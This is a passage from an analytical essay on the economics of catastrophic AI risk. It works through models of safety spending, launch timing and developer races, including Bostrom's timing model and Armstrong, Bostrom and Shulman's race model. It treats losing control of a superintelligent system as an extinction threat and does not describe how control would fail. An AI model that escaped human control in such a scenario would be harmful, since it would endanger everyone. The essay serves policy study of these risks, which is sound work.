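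Both effects have exceptions. Andersson and Treich cite a finding by Andersson that a background risk raises the value of safety if people see the two risks as mutually exclusive, because the why-bother effect then disappears. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, re-examined the dead-anyway effect, which vanishes if people can buy annuities. An annuity pays an income for life and leaves nothing to the estate, so the money left by those who die early helps fund payments to those who live. This exception does not apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors to receive the payments.

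Pratt and Zeckhauser also warn governments not to spend as freely as a dying patient would, and recommend correcting for the dead-anyway effect when society pays. The patient's money is nearly useless to him, but public money comes from taxpayers who expect to live. The correction matters most when a few people are in great danger and everyone else is fairly safe. It would change little for a catastrophe that threatened all taxpayers equally.

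DeShazo and Cameron (2024), in *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, offer some evidence of how people behave. They asked a representative sample of more than 1,600 people to choose among programmes that would reduce their risk from eleven major health threats. People who thought another illness was the greater danger wanted less protection against the one a programme targeted, as the why-bother effect predicts. Those who had already had an illness could want more than three times as much protection against its return. The respondents had not given up on safety, but were mostly moving effort towards what they saw as the larger risk. People can't do that when the larger risk is truly irreducible, so the survey provides little evidence of how they would behave then.

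### Paying too much for zero

Richard Zeckhauser devised a question about Russian roulette that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous in 1979. A player can pay to have one bullet removed from a six-chamber revolver before he pulls the trigger. Would he pay as much to go from four bullets to three as from one to none?

Most people would pay more to remove the only bullet. But each purchase raises the chance of survival by exactly one-sixth, and the dead-anyway effect means that a rational player should pay more when there are four. With $600,000, no heirs and every dollar equally useful, he should pay up to $200,000 to go from four bullets to three, and only $100,000 to go from one to none. (There is no why-bother effect here, because only one chamber fires and the bullets are mutually exclusive.)

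Psychologists call the extra weight people give to eliminating a risk completely the certainty effect, or zero-risk bias. In *Probabilistic Insurance*, Wakker, Thaler and Tversky measured a closely related effect by surveying people about an insurance policy that had a small chance of not paying a claim. People wanted more than 20% off the premium to accept a 1% chance of non-payment, while the standard theory of rational choice implies a discount of only about 1%.

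The futility claim takes this bias to its limit by placing all the value on removing the last bullet. It is sometimes reasonable to pay extra to eliminate a risk completely. A country that has eradicated a disease can stop vaccinating against it, and a fully insured homeowner can stop saving in case of a fire. But these savings can be listed and priced, and they don't make partial reduction worth any less.

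### Thorstad's "High risk, low reward"

A more serious challenge, from the philosopher David Thorstad, concerns risks spread over time. His blog post about it starts with Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody. After the first war, survivors could rebuild civilisation, while the second also destroys all the centuries that would have followed. Many philosophers conclude that preventing extinction has astronomical value, and that the value is greatest if the risk is high. *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that a high risk lowers that value.

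Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that each century carries the same chance r of extinction. Humanity gets through one century with probability 1 − r, through two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If humanity were certain to survive this century, the future would be worth v/r, because the factor (1 − r) for this century would drop out. Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction f but doesn't change the risk in later centuries. This century's risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of reaching the next century rises by fr. The gain in expected value is fr × v/r = fv.

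Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk gains the same amount whether the risk is high or low. At a risk of 1% per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, and halving this century's risk gains half a century. At 20%, the future is worth only four centuries, but the gain is still half a century. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger but protects less of a future, and the two effects cancel exactly. A cut of fixed size, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking one percentage point off this century's risk gains a full century if r is 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if r is 20%.

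This is the why-bother effect applied over time, with u representing the dangers of later centuries. The derivation is valid, and it undermines any argument that safety work must be worth almost any sacrifice because the risk is so high. But safety work still has value, because half a century of human life is an enormous benefit. In a version of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad allows that reducing the risk may be valuable, though "perhaps not astronomically so".

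The usual reply is to question the assumption that the risk stays constant. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will soon fall to a very low level. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and one in 1,000 in every century after that. If humanity survived this century, it would have an expected 1,000 centuries of value, counting the present one. Halving the present risk would raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and so gain 100 expected centuries. The size of the present risk also matters again, because halving a risk of 2% would gain only ten.

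The result depends heavily on how long the danger lasts. If the 20% risk continues for ten centuries before it falls, halving the first century's risk gains about 14 centuries. The result also depends on how far the risk falls. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog reply to Thorstad's work, calculates that even a 0.001% risk every thousand years leaves only about a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

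Thorstad thinks the time of perils hypothesis lacks good support, but its defenders don't need it to be probable. If it has a one-in-ten chance of being true with the numbers above, and Thorstad's constant risk of 20% applies otherwise, halving this century's risk still gains more than ten centuries on average. This won't much reassure people who distrust arguments that rest on small chances of huge rewards.

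For AI, the hypothesis seems plausible. Much of the danger may come from building powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them, and a lasting solution would remove that part of the danger. But developers keep building more capable systems, and methods that control one generation may fail on the next. A decision-maker who is unsure whether the hypothesis holds can start with the value of safety work to people already alive, which doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries.

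### Judging several catastrophes together

So far we have treated u as fixed, but part of it may be a danger that somebody else could remove, such as a pandemic. The value of work on AI then depends on what society does about pandemics, and vice versa. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails when society faces several potential catastrophes. Even if averting each one is worth its cost, society should not necessarily avert them all. The paper develops a rule for choosing which ones to avert.

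An invented example shows one way this can happen. A society has 100 units of wealth, which matter only if it survives, and two independent dangers each have a 20% chance of destroying it. Removing either danger costs 19 units. If the society does nothing, its expected wealth is 0.64 × 100, or 64. If it removes one danger, its expected wealth is 0.8 × 81, or 64.8, so either project is worthwhile by itself. If it removes both, it is certain to survive but has only 62 units, which is worse than doing nothing. This happens because paying for the first project leaves the society poorer, so the second takes a larger share of its wealth.

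Judging dangers separately can also lead a society to do too little. Suppose that two independent dangers each have a 90% chance of killing everyone, that survival is worth 100 points, and that removing either danger means giving up 20 points whatever happens afterwards. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, a gain of 9 points for the 20 given up. An agency responsible for only one danger would reasonably refuse. Removing both raises the chance to 100%, a gain of 99 points for the 40 given up. If each of two agencies treats the other's danger as irreducible, both will refuse, and the society will probably die even though removing both dangers would have been worth it.

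Before using a large u as a reason to do less about AI, a decision-maker should check which risks u includes, because some of them may be another department's responsibility.

### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) through reduced economic activity to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. One danger Jones has in mind is that somebody could use AI to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. The comparison shows how much a country has been willing to give up, but not whether it was right to do so.

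His main calculation uses the value of a statistical life. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger would arrive over the next two decades, spreading the cost over that period could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money was effective enough.

That calculation applies the $10 million figure to a much larger risk than the ones it is based on. DeShazo and Cameron explain that economists get such figures by asking what people will pay for a tiny change in risk, perhaps one in a million, and scaling it up. A 1% risk is ten thousand times larger. Paying for that much safety makes people noticeably poorer, so each further reduction is harder to afford. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the high-payment effect.

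Jones therefore also models how much to spend on safety work. He finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no value. This result largely doesn't depend on the dispute over Thorstad's argument, because it is based only on benefits to people who are already alive.

The optimal spending varies a lot with the assumptions. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investment newsletter's summary of the paper, reports that the optimum is still 8.3% of GDP a year if the assumed ten-year risk is halved. If spending can remove only 20% of the risk instead of half, the optimum is 5.9%. If people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren, it rises to 29.5%. The 5.9% figure is the most relevant to the futility claim, because it is more than most countries spend on defence even though four-fifths of the risk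 would remain.

Jones's figures also give a rough break-even point. One per cent of GDP is less than $1,000 per American. At $10 million per life, a year of spending at that level pays for itself if it lowers everyone's chance of dying by 0.01 percentage points. Even if u were 90%, x would have to fall by only 0.1 percentage points under the survival formula. At such a high u, the dead-anyway and why-bother effects would shift this threshold by an amount that depends on what the money could have bought before the catastrophe.

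The weakest part of the calculation is the estimate of how much a given budget lowers the chance of catastrophe. Nobody knows this, so Jones has to assume an answer. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, and it is far from clear that safety researchers could spend that much well. The first few billion would probably achieve more than the last, since researchers can begin with the most promising work. Some safety work also requires more time than money, as when a developer waits for better methods and goes without the technology's benefits in the meantime.

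## Deciding whether and when to build if the risk never reaches zero

A decision-maker with no rivals can build now, never build, or build later, since waiting for better methods can make a system safer. An invented example shows how an irreducible risk affects each option.

A successful launch is worth 100 points and a catastrophe is worth 0. The reducible risk is 20% today, and a year of research would lower it to 15%. Life without the technology is worth 0.45 points a year, with a 1% chance each year that some other disaster ends it. It would therefore last 100 years on average, which makes never building worth 45 points. By the survival formula, the other two options are worth:

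build now = 100 × (1 − u) × 0.80

build in a year = 0.45 + 0.99 × 100 × (1 − u) × 0.85

The 0.45 is the value of the year before the launch, and 0.99 is the chance of getting through it.

| Irreducible risk (u) | Build now | Build in a year | Never build | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 84.6 | 45 | In a year |
| 30% | 56 | 59.4 | 45 | In a year |
| 45% | 44 | 46.7 | 45 | In a year |
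| 60% | 32 | 34.1 | 45 | Never |
| 90% | 8 | 8.9 | 45 | Never |

Waiting beats building now in every row. The irreducible risk multiplies the value of a launch by 1 − u at either date, so it cannot make the earlier launch the better one. But it doesn't change the 45 points from never building, so in this example never building becomes the best choice once u passes about 47%. Someone who puts u at 60% would therefore do better never to build than to hurry.

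Building now is best only if waiting barely reduces the risk. When u is 0%, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the reducible risk by just 0.4 percentage points.

Waiting is worth even more if it reveals how large u is. Suppose u is equally likely to be 0% or 60%, and a year of research would show which. Building now is worth 56 points on average. Waiting is worth 64.8, because the decision-maker can build if u is 0% and abandon the project if it is 60%. If the research didn't reveal u, waiting and then building would be worth 59.4.

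### When delay adds danger

These results assume that u is the same at both dates. If a year's delay raised u from 0% to more than about 5.5%, building now would be better. That could happen if chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause and developers then made a sudden, more dangerous leap when it ended. Rivals could also use the time, as later sections discuss. Building now would also be better if the yearly chance of some other disaster were above about 6.4% instead of 1%.

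Never building is a worse option if the irreducible danger exists whether or not anyone builds the system. An irreducible risk (u) of 60% would then reduce the value of never building from 45 points to 18, well below the 32 points from building now. Waiting a year would still be the best of the three options, slightly ahead of building now.

The example also treats a good outcome as equally valuable whenever it arrives. For people who would die in the meantime, it isn't.

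### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, has made the most careful case for speed on behalf of people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building superintelligence is more like having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them, including ageing.

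His simplest model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's yearly chance of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch with probability p of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%.

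Bostrom then lets the decision-maker wait while safety research lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best waiting time depends on the initial risk and how quickly it falls.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
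| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The 20% column shows the trade-off. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, another year of research removes about 2 percentage points of it. But a person with 40 years left has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and so of missing an 80% chance of a very long life. That is a loss of 2 points, about equal to the gain. At this rate of progress, the best policy is to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%.

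In the top row, safety research does nothing, so the whole risk is irreducible and the best choice is either "now" or "never". Adding a separate irreducible risk of 60% to the 8-month case lengthens the best wait to about 13 months. So death from ageing and disease creates the hurry in Bostrom's model, and an irreducible risk from AI slightly reduces that hurry.

He also tries more complex assumptions. If people discount future years by 3% a year, the 8-month wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, they should launch at once. If they are reluctant to gamble the years they already have for a much longer life, the wait is 1.1 years, and they launch at a risk of about 18%.

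A more detailed model assumes that safety research goes fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to study. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year and 5% a year for the following five years. The best pause before launch is about 4 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80% or more. Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it fully. This differs from racing because the pause comes when a racing developer would be most eager to launch.

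He also models safety tests, which a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. Testing lengthens the average pause in some scenarios and shortens it in others. In one scenario, it extends the pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. When tests are available, the best plan is a rule for responding to their results instead of a fixed launch date.

These results depend heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life, a figure Bostrom calls conservative. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%, and the 8-month wait would become nearly 11 years.

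### Future generations and consent

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Counting future generations as well changes how much is lost by waiting. A person who dies of old age before the launch still gets none of its benefits, but civilisation continues, and its later members can benefit. The chance that civilisation ends during the wait then matters most.

Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year. If we use it in Bostrom's timing rule in place of the 2.5% yearly chance that a person dies, and treat the future as very long, the wait grows from 8 months to about 29 years and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 0.9%. This assumes that research could keep cutting the risk by a tenth every year for three decades, which may be optimistic. Even so, whose interests we count affects the result more than almost anything else in the model.

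A commenter on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality, and people alive today might then never have been born. Bostrom had already written, in reply to an earlier comment on a different point, that he would not defend the paper's restriction to existing people as the correct moral view, though it might be part of a more complicated one. He had set aside the question of which date would minimise the risk of extinction. Another commenter defended the restriction by saying that most people care mainly about themselves and those close to them. That may be true, but many of those people also want their grandchildren to have children.

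The comparison with surgery raises the problem of consent, since a patient can refuse an operation. Bostrom answers that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the odds. This is fair, but a single launch would affect eight billion people. By Bostrom's own account, they would rationally choose different dates, because old and sick people gain more from an early launch than young and healthy people do. His calculation can inform a vote on the date, but it doesn't give a company the right to choose the date for everyone.

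Olle Haggstrom, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, fears that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he reaches 65. He calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's model implies that, other things being equal, a man of his age should want an earlier launch than a younger person should. But Bostrom recognises that people may disagree about how dangerous AI is, and someone who expects a disaster has little reason to want an earlier launch.

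### Risks that depend on time and risks that depend on change

A state risk is a danger that lasts as long as the world stays in some condition, such as the danger from the existence of nuclear weapons. A transition risk is a danger that comes from making a change, such as launching a new kind of AI. Bostrom's patient faces a state risk from heart disease every day he leaves it untreated, and a transition risk once, if he has the operation. In the points example, the 1% yearly chance of another disaster is a state risk, while u and x are transition risks.

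Delay adds years of state risk. It doesn't change an irreducible transition risk, but it lowers a reducible one if researchers use the time well.

The best-known argument that speed can be safer is mainly about state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, model the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. (Aschenbrenner is the author of *Situational Awareness*.) In their first model, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If X is the hazard rate added up over all future time, then:

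chance of never suffering a catastrophe = e^(−X)

If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, the total hazard over time, X, is infinite, and a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If the rate falls quickly enough, X is finite, and faster progress lowers it by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. In this model, permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain even at a fairly safe level of technology, because the small yearly risk is repeated forever.

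Trammell and Aschenbrenner also offer a reason to expect the hazard rate to fall. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. Risk can then rise early in development and fall later. They call this pattern an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the inverted U that economists have drawn for pollution and national income.

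In their illustrative simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and rises for roughly another 25 years before falling. The chance of long-term survival is 65%. A sudden jump that put all technology ten years ahead would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump also added a one-time risk of more than about 1.1%, it would lower the chance of survival overall. By comparison, one year of research in the points example removes five percentage points of reducible risk.

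The effect of speed on transition risk depends on how it changes the danger of each step. Suppose developers complete a fixed series of experiments in half the time. If the hazard rate doubles, the total risk stays the same. If haste makes each experiment more dangerous, so that the hazard rate quadruples, the total risk doubles. If the hazard rate rises by less than double, the total risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can widen the range of cases in which speed is safer, but the result remains ambiguous. A race that leads developers to cut testing short probably makes each experiment more dangerous and so raises the total risk.

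Their results on state risk also assume that all technology speeds up together. In one of their examples, long-term survival becomes impossible when a dangerous technology accelerates while the measures that contain it keep improving at the old pace. Racing to build AI could easily have this effect if capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them.

The Kuznets curve itself is also in dispute. A *Summary* of Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" reports his objection to the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, which made risk depend on consumption, although technology plausibly drives the most worrying risks. A society could become willing to consume less and still keep inventing dangerous things. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model survives this criticism. In it, technology raises the hazard rate directly, but society can always lower the rate by spending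 the gains from growth on safety. That may not be true of AI, since nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence reliably, however much they spend.

The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". This counts against stopping all technological progress forever, but it doesn't show that AI development should speed up, since a positive rate can be lower than the present one.

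*Strategy* (2026), a commentary on that version in the business newsletter 2PM, tells executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's explanation that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In the 2024 version, they also warn that their argument is not a case against regulating dangerous technologies, because one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model is by bringing strict regulation sooner.

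### How much extinction risk economic growth can justify

Bostrom measures the benefits of AI mainly in years of life. Jones (2024), the economist whose estimates of safety spending appeared earlier, asks in *The AI Dilemma* how much extinction risk faster economic growth would justify. In one of his models, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year.

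A simplified calculation with invented numbers illustrates this choice. Suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year gains 10% of a year's consumption. It also brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six years' consumption, an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, so the planner should run it. As people grow richer, however, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption. When a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the gain and the loss are equal, and the planner should switch the AI off.

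How soon the planner stops depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, the planner stops after 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer, if they survive, and the total risk of extinction over the period is 33%. If the benefit shrinks faster, so that a person's welfare has an upper limit (here, a risk aversion of 2), the planner stops after four and a half years. Consumption is then 57% higher and the total risk is about 4%.

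Bostrom notes that Jones's results likewise depend heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value. People who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore disagree widely about how much of it to use.

Under the second assumption, with the numbers above, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 units to 7, so nobody should accept a one-time extinction risk of more than one in seven to get it. Faster, Please!, which favours acceleration, acknowledges Jones's argument for caution and the exception he makes for AI that lengthens lives. Extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money, and they offset the deaths that a catastrophe would cause. The best case for accepting a large risk therefore depends far more on medicine than on economic growth.

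In that model, the planner decides how long to run the AI, and the yearly risk stays the same. The model therefore leaves out the main reason for waiting, which is that research may make the AI safer. Houlden's 2024 extension, *The AI Dilemma*, lets the planner pause for such research. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing is best in some cases.

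## Working out whether a shared danger makes rivals cooperate

The decision-makers in the last two sections had no rivals. Suppose a second developer is building a similar system, and a disaster at either company would kill everyone at both. The first developer can make only its own system safer, so the risk from its rival's system is irreducible for it.

### Interdependent security

Kunreuther and Heal analysed this problem for airlines in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it has no time to screen bags transferred from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came aboard this way. Somebody checked it in at Malta, and it passed through Frankfurt and London uninspected.

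The model also applies to two AI developers, A and B. Each can give up c points to do safety work that makes its own system harmless. If a developer skips the work, its system has a probability p of causing a disaster in which the developer loses L points. If its rival skips the work, the rival's system has a probability q of causing the developer the same loss. The two dangers are independent, and two disasters are no worse than one. In this invented example, p and q are both 0.2, L is 100 and c is 18.

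If B does the safety work, A pays 18 by doing it too and faces an expected loss of pL, or 20, by skipping it. So A does the work if:

c < pL

If B skips the work, A loses 18 + 20 = 38 points by doing it, since B's system still threatens A. By skipping it, A loses pL + (1 − p)qL, which is 20 + 16 = 36. (The factor 1 − p is there because B's system adds to the loss only if A's own system hasn't already caused it.) Comparing the two, A does the work only if:

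c < p(1 − q)L

The right-hand side is 16, so A skips the work if it costs 18. The table shows each developer's loss, with A's first.

| | B does the safety work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | 18, 18 | 38, 20 |
| **A skips it** | 20, 38 | 36, 36 |

There are two equilibria, one where both developers do the work and one where both skip it. In either case, neither developer gains by switching alone, but each loses twice as much when both skip the work as when both do it.

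A's safety work saves it 20 points when B is careful but only 16 when B is careless, because in a fifth of cases B's system would have destroyed A anyway. The 20 points are multiplied by the factor 1 − u from the survival formula, with B's risk in place of u. A gives up 18 points to do the work, so the futility claim is correct for A only when B is careless. B, in turn, is careless because its own safety work isn't worth doing while A is careless. If both agreed to do the work, each would halve its loss, and neither would want to break the agreement.

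The result depends on how many points a developer loses by doing the work. Below 16 points, each developer does the work whatever the other does. Between 20 and 36, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 24, for instance, both would rather do the work and lose 24 points each than both skip it and lose 36, but each could save 4 points by leaving the work to the other.

Kunreuther and Heal also show that a small change can be enough to move from the bad equilibrium to the good one. With these numbers, a fine of just over 2 points for skipping the work makes taking care the best choice even when the rival is careless, so nobody pays it. They also consider making each party liable for the damage it does to others. That could work for airlines, but a developer has no reason to fear a lawsuit over a disaster if no courts would be left to hear it.

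With more developers, each has much less incentive to take care when the others don't. A shared AI catastrophe is like a computer infection, which can spread from one machine to damage a whole network, whereas a bomb in a suitcase can destroy only one plane. If A is one of ten developers and the other nine are careless, the chance that none of the nine causes a disaster is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. A's safety work then lowers its risk of disaster by only 2.7 percentage points instead of 20, and this reduction shrinks towards zero as the number of careless developers grows.

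But an agreement need not include everybody at the start. Suppose the work costs 10 points and six of the ten developers commit to it. Each of the other four now faces three careless rivals instead of nine, so the work saves it 20 × 0.8³, or 10.2 points. That is more than the work costs, so it joins too. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives general conditions for this kind of tipping when the parties differ from one another.

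The main thing missing from the model is a prize for coming first. An airline that skips screening saves money but doesn't put the other airlines out of business. If a developer loses its lead by being cautious, c could easily rise from 18 points to well above 20. The game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement would no longer enforce itself.

### A race that rewards risk-taking

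The model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) centres on the prize for building the first powerful AI. Several teams compete for it. Each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

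Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with full enmity, and let capability range from 0 to 1. Nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth s, the chance that the winner's AI succeeds, so the gain is 0.01 × s. But the team had a 50% chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by 0.01, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain exceeds the loss as long as s is above 0.5. Both teams therefore reduce their precautions until s is 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. In general:

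safety level = range of capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With capability again ranging from 0 to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
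|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity makes every race in the table more dangerous, which matters for premise 5, that the rivals are less careful or have worse aims. Convincing both sides that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction increases their enmity and therefore the chance of an actual disaster. Premise 5 may still be true, but it is a reason to fear the race as well as to try to win it.

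More surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking more risk, so it drops its precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead. A leader that is 0.2 ahead with full enmity chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought the real situation was near the first column, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today developers can test each other's released models, which puts them nearer to the last column.

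More teams usually mean more danger, as in the table, but they can mean less when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case the weak teams are the ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

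All the risk in this model is reducible, because a safety level of 1 removes it. An irreducible risk would make the winning AI fail with some probability u however careful its team was. This would multiply the value of every outcome by the same factor, 1 − u, so the teams would choose exactly the same precautions as before. They also couldn't avoid the risk, because the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI.

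### When the danger outweighs the prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries developing AI that can replace people in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses whether to race or develop at a normal pace, and exactly one will get there first. If only one of them races, it is more likely to win. If either races, both face the extra danger of hurried development, including the danger of losing control of the AI.

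Suppose, with invented numbers, that coming first is worth 100 points and coming second is worth 20. Two countries that make the same choice each have a 50% chance of winning, and a country that races alone has a 70% chance. The table shows the expected value to one country.

| | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the normal pace | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 66 | 46 |
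| Both race | 50 | 30 |
| The other races alone | 34 | 14 |

When the shared cost is 10, a country gains 6 points by racing alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, it loses 14 points by racing alone, so this is an assurance game. The game changes where the shared cost equals the advantage of racing:

(increase in the chance of winning) × (value of first place − value of second place)

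Here that is 0.2 × 80, or 16 points. But in both columns, a country that expects its rival to race does 16 points better by racing too, because it will suffer the shared loss anyway. A greater danger therefore makes an agreement possible but doesn't produce one. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the countries would still need ways to check on each other, which a later section covers.

Both countries also have to believe in the danger. Suppose one estimates the shared harm at 30 and the other at 10. The second will race whatever the first does. The first knows this, so it races too, although it would gladly have kept an agreement. One powerful government or company that dismisses the danger altogether, as Andreessen does, is enough to start a race among others who fear it.

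It is convenient but doubtful to assume that the shared loss is the same whether one country races or both do. If a second racer raised the loss from 30 to 50 points, a country would get 10 points by joining the race and 14 by staying out. Restraint would then be the best choice even against a rival certain to race. Abraham and colleagues list the fixed loss among the assumptions that future work could change. They also mention that coming second may have advantages, such as being able to copy the leader's work.

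In a version with repeated rounds, countries also earn returns from ordinary AI along the way. When the shared cost is 10, a country gets the extra 6 points for being the only one to race only if the race ends in that round. If there is a 50% chance of that, careful development has to earn 6 points more per round than racing to keep the countries cooperating. If the chance is 10%, a difference of 0.7 points is enough. So cooperation is easier when the end of the race seems far off, provided that careful development earns more in the meantime. It might if customers preferred reliable products. Countries can also threaten to race forever after a single breach, but only if they can detect it.

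### Which part of the danger counts

The shared cost in this model includes only the danger that racing adds. Suppose AI built at the normal pace also carries an irreducible risk that takes 20 points from each country. Every number in the table falls by 20, and the differences between them stay the same. A risk that remains under joint restraint therefore gives rivals no reason to agree on restraint.

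But restraint can also mean building nothing, and then the whole irreducible risk counts against building. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, models this choice by assuming that nothing happens if neither side builds, while the winner of a race may lose control of its AI. If that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a side gains by building alone only when the chance of disaster is below 10%, and above that the game is an assurance game.

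This answers people who say that an agreement makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. The post also correctly points out that the 10% threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the fear of losing affects how much trust an agreement requires. If winning is worth 10 points, losing −10 and a disaster −90, and the chance of disaster is 20%, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If losing is worth −50 instead, that figure rises to 71%. A government that regards defeat as ruinous could therefore sincerely want an agreement and still not trust its rival enough to rely on one.

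A commenter on the post objected that for a leader who hopes AI will cure ageing, the benefit of winning could be far more than a ninth of the harm from a disaster. If the benefit and harm are equal in size, the crossover rises from 10% to 50%. Bostrom's argument about people who would otherwise die soon also raises the crossover.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about a race to superintelligence, which it calls a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

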